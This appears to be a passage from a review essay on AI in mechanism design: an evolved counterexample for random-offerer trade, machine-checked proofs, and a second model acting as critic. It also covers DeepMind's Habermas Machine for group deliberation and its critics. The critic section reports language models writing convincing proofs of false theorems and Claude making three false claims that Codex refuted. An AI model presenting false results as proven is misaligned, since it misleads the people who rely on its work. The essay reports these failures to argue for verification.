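In bilateral trade, one seller owns an item that one buyer may want, and neither knows what it is worth to the other. Ideally, they would trade whenever the buyer values it more than the seller does, but the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem shows that no mechanism can always achieve this if honesty must be optimal on average, participation must be voluntary and the budget must balance.

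In the random-offerer mechanism, a coin toss decides whether the buyer or the seller names a price, and the other can only accept or refuse. Suppose Ana owns a painting worth 0.4 to her and Ben values it at 0.6, and each knows only that the other's value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If Ana makes the offer, her most profitable price is 0.7, which Ben refuses. If Ben makes it, his best price is 0.3, which Ana refuses. Either way they miss a gain of 0.2. Averaged over all possible values, the mechanism yields a gain of 1/8, while the ideal gain is 1/6, or 4/3 as much.

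Researchers once conjectured that this ratio never exceeds 2, whatever the distributions. Two papers refuted the conjecture in 2021, one of them with an explicit example where the ratio is about 2.02. Fei proved in 2022 that the ratio never exceeds 3.15.

Cai and colleagues kept the buyer's distribution from the earlier example, in which the chance that the buyer values the item at m or more is 1/m, for whole numbers m up to 20,000. A seller with cost s who asks for p then expects a profit of (p − s)/p, or 1 − s/p. If her cost is positive, this rises with p, so she asks for 20,000, which only one buyer in 20,000 accepts.

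The search changed only the code for the distribution of the seller's cost, starting from a uniform one, and the fitness score was the ratio itself. If z is the cost rescaled to run from almost 0 to 1, the best program gave a cumulative probability of

0.2z^a + 0.8z⁴, with a = 0.15 + 0.05 sin(2πz).

About four fifths of the sellers in this mixture have high costs, typically around 84% of the maximum, and most of the others have very low costs. Cai and colleagues call the sine wave critical but do not report the ratio without it.

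In this example, the ideal gains from trade are 1.2322. The mechanism achieves 0.3312 when the seller makes the offer and 0.8565 when the buyer does, or 0.5939 on average. The ideal gains are therefore 2.0749 times this average, so the mechanism can lose more than half of the possible gains. Bergemann, Cai and colleagues proved, with a language model's help, that the best rule compatible with people's incentives always achieves at least half.

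The new record is only about 0.05 higher than the old one, so rounding errors could have mattered. The researchers rounded every probability to a multiple of 10⁻¹⁵ and did the calculation in whole numbers. For each possible cost and value, the program found the most profitable offer and added up the resulting gains exactly. This proves the bound for the rounded distribution, and a single example is enough to show that the worst case is at least that bad. The exact ratio for the smooth formula is still unknown.

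Even with exact arithmetic, the published figures depend on an assumption about how indifferent sellers choose a price. About 4.5% of the sellers in the example have a cost of zero and expect the same profit at any price. The figures are correct only if these sellers also ask for 20,000. If they asked for 1 instead, the ratio would be about 1.5. The bound still holds, because giving these sellers a tiny positive cost would make 20,000 their best price and barely change the gains.

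The team also evolved the buyer's distribution after the seller's, which raised the ratio to 2.08. Evolving both at once made slower progress and did not get past 2.07.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Strategyproofness covers every possible lie, so it needs a proof, and a proof assistant such as Lean can check one step by step.

Researchers were formally checking mechanisms designed by people long before language models could help. *Computer-aided verification in mechanism design* (2015) formally proves that a general method for turning an algorithm into a mechanism makes honesty the best strategy on average. It treats truthfulness as a relation between two runs of the same program, one on an honest report and one on a lie. It adapts specialised techniques from program verification because general-purpose tools needed too much manual work.

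Language models have since made it much easier to write formal proofs. *EconCSLib* (2026) is an AI-generated Lean library with modules on auctions, matching markets and social choice. According to the paper, frontier models became good enough at Lean in early 2026 to formalise non-trivial research, but cannot yet do trustworthy verification without further support.

Nobody seems to have published a machine-checked proof that a rule from one of these searches is truthful. The rule for five residents would be a good candidate because it depends only on the order of the reported positions and on which resident is heavy, so a proof would have a limited number of cases. Trying to formalise the claim that the stops always go to the first and fourth residents would also have exposed the mistake.

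Lean can certify only that a statement follows from its premises. If someone formalised the bus-stop rule from its description instead of its code, the proof could be valid but apply to a different rule. A person still has to compare the formal statement with the program and with what the town wanted. *EconCSLib* includes an interface for human validation.

### A second model as critic

Most mechanism proofs are still informal, and a language model can write a convincing proof of something false. In a benchmark cited in Moran Koren's *Theorist Toolbox*, the strongest model tested wrote such proofs for about 29% of the false theorems it received. Koren concludes from his experiment on university grading that outside verification matters more than the model's capability.

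Koren's best evidence comes from the run in which OpenAI's Codex, using GPT-5.5, tried to refute the work of Claude Opus 4.8. Koren decided which objections were valid, and three of Claude's claims failed.

- Claude claimed that a modified formula for adjusting grades would leave students with nothing to gain from an easier course in any sample. Codex found a small counterexample, and the claim holds only on average.
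- Claude claimed that the payments used to discourage instructors from inflating grades would balance the budget. Codex's challenge led to a proof that no smooth payment rule can do this while keeping honest grading the best choice whatever other instructors do.
- Claude claimed that students would lack this incentive, even on average, only if the adjustment for each student left out that student's own grades. The standard adjustment already had this property.

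In another run, a reviewing agent rejected a plan to reward honest grading. The plan scored each instructor against a statistic that was independent of what she had observed about her students. She would therefore do best to always report the expected average. In a small test, this constant report scored −1.130, better than the −1.348 for honest reporting.

These cases show that a critic can catch serious errors, but they don't show that verification matters more than capability. Claude Opus 4.8 did the main work in all three runs, so Koren never varied the capability of the model being checked. A weaker critic might have missed the counterexample. The experiment covers one problem, Koren judged the objections himself, and he did not count how many of Codex's objections were wrong. He also labels the paper's mathematics as unverified.

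Koren suggests repeating a derivation under a different framing to check whether the results agree. Two of his runs produced the same formula for how much one course enrolment improves the accuracy of everyone's adjusted grades, though neither had access to the other's output. Because both runs used Claude, they could contain the same mistakes, so he recommends deriving the formula again with a different model.

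## Writing one group statement from many opinions

Google DeepMind built the Habermas Machine to help people with different political views find common ground. It needs language models every time a group uses it, whereas an auction or bus-stop rule can run without the model that wrote it. One model drafts statements for the group, and another predicts how each member would rank them. People chose how to combine these predicted rankings, but the second model learned from earlier participants what makes someone endorse a statement.

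### From private opinions to a shared text

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments with 5,734 participants in the United Kingdom, usually in groups of five. Each participant has five minutes to write a private paragraph on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A version of Chinchilla, a DeepMind model from 2022, reads all the paragraphs and drafts 16 group statements. A much smaller version uses each person's paragraph to predict how that person would rank the drafts. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings to pick a winner.

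The machine repeats this process to produce several winning statements. The participants then rank these statements, and the same voting rule picks the group's choice from their rankings. The participants criticise the chosen statement, again in private, and the machine uses their criticisms and original opinions to write revised versions of it. After another vote, each participant says whether they prefer the original statement or the revised one. The whole process takes about 15 minutes per question.

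The researchers trained the smaller model on rankings by earlier participants. It gives each statement a score r for each person, and the predicted chance that the person prefers statement s to statement t is

1 / (1 + e^(r(t) − r(s))).

If s scores 1 point higher than t, the predicted chance that the person prefers s to t is 73%. The simulated election uses only the order of the scores, so a slight predicted preference counts as much as a strong one.

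### Counting the votes with the Schulze method

The voting rule is the Schulze method, which compares the statements in pairs. A statement wins if it beats each of the others by majority vote. But majority preferences can also form a cycle, so that no statement beats all the others. Suppose seven people rank three statements about the voting age: A would lower it for local elections only, B would keep it at 18 and teach more politics in schools, and C would lower it for all elections.

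| People | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 2 | C | A | B |

A beats B by 5 to 2, B beats C by 5 to 2, and C beats A by 4 to 3. To break the circle, the Schulze method also counts indirect victories, each of which is only as strong as the weakest majority in its chain. A beats C indirectly, through B, with a strength of 5, while C beats A directly with a strength of only 4. A also beats B with a strength of 5, while B's indirect victory over A, through C, has a strength of 4. A therefore wins. (With five people, a circle of three statements always ends in a tie.)

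The method also prevents similar statements from splitting the vote, which matters because a language model may write several drafts that differ by only a few words. Suppose four of seven people support a proposal, but two prefer one version of it and two prefer another. If only first choices counted, the alternative would win with 3 votes to 2 for each version. Under the Schulze method, each version beats the alternative by 4 to 3.

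But the method can choose a statement that a large minority detests. Suppose five group members would rate their agreement with two statements from 1 to 7 as follows.

| Statement | Three members | Other two members | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 7 | 1 | 4.6 | 1 |
| E | 6 | 5 | 5.6 | 5 |

D wins by three votes to two, although everybody could live with E. An earlier version of the system, from 2022, used social welfare functions, and both the average and the minimum would have selected E. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) explain that such formulas assume strength of feeling can be compared between people, and may reward those who exaggerate. They add that a designer could change the voting rule to give minorities more influence.

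### Comparison with human mediators

In 75 groups of six, the researchers randomly chose one member as a mediator, who wrote a statement for the other five. The mediators received training and could earn a bonus of up to about half their base pay, but they were not professionals. The other participants preferred the machine's statement to the mediator's 56% of the time.

The human mediators never saw any criticisms, so the experiment compared only first statements. The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words to the mediators' 105, and length affected people's ratings. Participants still agreed more with the machine's statements after Tessler and colleagues adjusted for length.

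Outside judges found the machine's statements clearer and more informative. According to the paper's summary, they also perceived the statements as fairer, but the detailed results show no significant difference in whether the judges thought the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view. The judges did think the machine's statements were less likely to express the writer's own opinion.

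The criticisms improved the group statements. In the three main samples, with 1,692 participants, people preferred the revised statement to the original 64% to 68% of the time. They might have preferred it just because they had put more work into it, so another 245 people wrote criticisms and then ranked statements from two versions of the machine, only one of which had received the criticisms. They preferred the statements from that version.

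### Whether people moved closer together

The researchers measured agreement in a group as the percentage of members on one side of a question minus the percentage on the other. If four of five people favour a lower voting age, agreement is 80 − 20 = 60. Agreement rose by an average of about eight points in the main samples. In a group of five, one person moving from the minority to the majority adds 40 points, so the average gain equals one such move in every five discussions. In one of the samples, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

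Agreement stayed the same in 75 groups whose members read and rated each other's opinions but received no joint statement. In an exploratory analysis, views did converge in discussions where a human mediator's statement had beaten the machine's. A good joint statement may therefore bring people's views closer together whether a person or a machine writes it.

### What happened to minority opinions

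To measure how much the minority influenced each statement, the researchers converted the texts to vectors (lists of numbers that represent meaning) and placed them on a line from "disagree" to "agree". They then estimated how much weight the minority's opinions had in determining each statement's position.

People in the minority made up 29% of their groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the original statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. On a scale where the majority's opinions are at 1 and the minority's at −1, the statement moves from 0.42 to 0.28. The minority's weight probably rose because they criticised the original statement more.

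The position on this line is a rough measure. It explained only 41% of the variation in participants' own ratings of their positions, and it can't show whether a statement included the minority's reasons. Overall, support moved towards the majority, even though the revised statements gave the minority extra weight. The majority grew in 29% to 32% of the discussions that began with a disagreement, and the minority grew in 20% to 26%.

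### A representative sample of the UK

Most participants came from an online recruitment platform. For a separate trial, the Sortition Foundation, which organises citizens' assemblies, recruited 200 people who matched the UK population in age, gender, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and region. They met online for three weekly one-hour sessions in April and May 2023 and discussed nine questions. Agreement within groups again increased. There was some evidence that opinion shifted across the whole assembly on five of the questions.

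| Position | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
| Try to reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

The evidence was strong for prisons and asylum and weaker for the other three. Views on Brexit did not change.

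Tessler and colleagues argue that the machine's own political leanings did not cause these shifts, because groups whose statements leaned further towards "agree" did not move significantly further in that direction. But the estimated effect was positive, and a bias that affected all groups equally would be hard to detect by comparing them. The assembly also had no expert testimony, which citizens' assemblies usually include, so the shifts don't show what people would have thought after hearing from experts.

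### What a goal of high endorsement leaves out

The Habermas Machine's objective is partly explicit and partly learned. The voting rule is explicit, so anyone can read it and argue for a different one. But the smaller model learned from earlier rankings what makes a statement acceptable to a particular person, so those criteria are not written in the code. If people tend to rank longer statements higher, the model may learn to favour length. Tessler and colleagues also warn in their 2026 paper that its predictions may be wrong for people who write in non-standard English or express themselves less clearly. In the example with statements D and E, one wrong prediction about a member of the majority would change the winner.

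They suggest letting participants see and correct the predictions. Participants' own votes are already a partial safeguard, but people can vote only on statements that have won a simulated election. The prediction step is also hard to drop because, in tests that removed parts of the system, the simulated election contributed most to the high endorsement.

Even perfect predictions would not guarantee a useful statement. Everyone in a group might endorse "young people's views matter and any change needs careful thought", but that statement would not tell a government whether to change the voting age. According to the 2026 paper, a larger group might get "short, bland statements", though the statements for small groups were informative.

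A popular statement can also be false. The machine does not check facts, and its designers say that ill-informed opinions may produce an ill-informed statement. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) notes in an example assessment that the machine does not inform participants and only looks for common ground among people who are already informed.

### Criticism from democratic theorists

Some critics object to making agreement the goal. Noema's *Democracy Needs Friction To Function* points out that the designers built the system to bring people together and then counted convergence as success. By that measure, a group that understood its disagreement better but stayed divided would have made no progress.

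Palomo Hernández argues in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* (2025) that the designers also misread Habermas, the philosopher they named the machine after. In his reading, Habermas wants participants to be open to agreement but does not treat agreement as the necessary outcome. Volpe makes a similar point in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, according to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026).

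Palomo Hernández also objects that the machine takes people's preferences as given and adds them up, when deliberation should help people decide what to want. This is only partly right, since many participants did change their minds. His objection that the process leaves out argument between citizens is stronger, because participants never had to defend their views to one another.

He also criticises the choice of topics. A language model generated the questions from 175 examples written by the researchers, who then removed questions they thought likely to provoke offensive comments. He concedes that a group could use the same machine for its own questions. In *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation*, Oleart and Palomo Hernández (2025) extend the criticism to a wider belief that technology can fix democratic problems.

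Henrik Skaug Sætra, who studies the ethics of technology, asks in *Computation and Deliberation* (Communications of the ACM) whether participants came to trust or respect one another. The study measured their views on the issues but not their attitudes towards each other. Sætra fears that the result is a "consensus machine", and that people may examine its statements less critically because they assume a computer is neutral.

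In the 2026 paper, the designers reply that common ground does not have to mean consensus. A group could endorse a statement saying that it agrees on one point and disagrees on another, and use it to plan further discussion. The designers say that people may be more honest in private, and that participants almost never reported feeling pressure to adopt a view. They accept that private mediation may do little to build trust and empathy, and consider it an open question whether a good proposal requires either. They say that people should treat the machine's statements as proposals they are free to reject.

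This addresses the complaint about forced consensus better than the complaint about missing conversation, because a statement can record people's disagreement even if they haven't talked to each other.

### From five people to a thousand

The experiments tested groups of at most five people. For a town of 1,000 residents, Tessler and colleagues propose 100 virtual tables of ten people. The machine would write a statement for each table, combine the statements from ten tables at a time, and then combine the ten results into one. Residents could inspect the statements at every stage.

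Such a hierarchy could let a minority decide the outcome. If each stage adopted the majority's position, a view could prevail with the support of only 216 of the 1,000 residents (six people at each of six tables in each of six clusters). Randomly assigning people to tables would make such an extreme case very unlikely, but grouping them by neighbourhood might not.

Instead of relying on a majority vote, *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) tries to write one statement for the least satisfied person. For each person, it measures the statement's perplexity, which is how poorly a language model prompted with that person's opinion predicts the wording. The statement's score is its highest perplexity, and lower is better. A statement with perplexities of 6 and 7 for two people would therefore beat one with 4 and 10.

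This protects the person whom a majority vote might ignore, but it uses the probability a model gives to a statement's wording in place of the person's endorsement. A person may reject a statement that the model rates as likely, or accept one that puts their view in unfamiliar words. The experiments used opinions from the Habermas Machine's published data.

### Putting people back into the conversation

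No independent team seems to have repeated the comparison with human mediators. Newer experiments test AI support for groups whose members do talk to each other, and one suggests that private communication through an AI system can backfire. *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) reports on 96 Korean participants in groups of three senior members and one junior member. In one version, the system posted its own arguments against the majority's view, which made the junior members feel less isolated and more satisfied. In another, it paraphrased views that the junior members had submitted privately and mixed them with its own arguments to hide their source. The junior members then participated more, but felt less safe and less satisfied. The senior members discounted the messages because they seemed to come from a machine, so the junior members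 felt ignored.

The Habermas Machine avoids part of this problem because everybody's opinion goes through it, not only the minority's. But its participants were strangers with no power over each other, unlike the members of a company or a university department.

*Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) uses AI before the discussion instead of during it. Participants reflected on a policy with a chatbot, reflected without one or watched an unrelated video, and then discussed the policy by text in groups of three. The chatbot was instructed to tell people who asked for facts to look them up themselves. Of the 1,465 people recruited, 1,173 were in groups whose members all finished. In 52.8% of the groups that discussed federal funding for public broadcasting, nobody held an opposing view. A town that wants people to work through a disagreement would have to put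 people with opposing views in the same group.

*Habermolt* (2026) argues that systems like the Habermas Machine save the mediator's time but not the participants', who still have to read, write and return as the discussion develops. It therefore gives people AI representatives that deliberate for them. The Habermas Machine already predicts people's votes, but people still cast their own. If a representative also answered the criticisms and approved the final text, high endorsement would mean little until the people it represented had read the statement.
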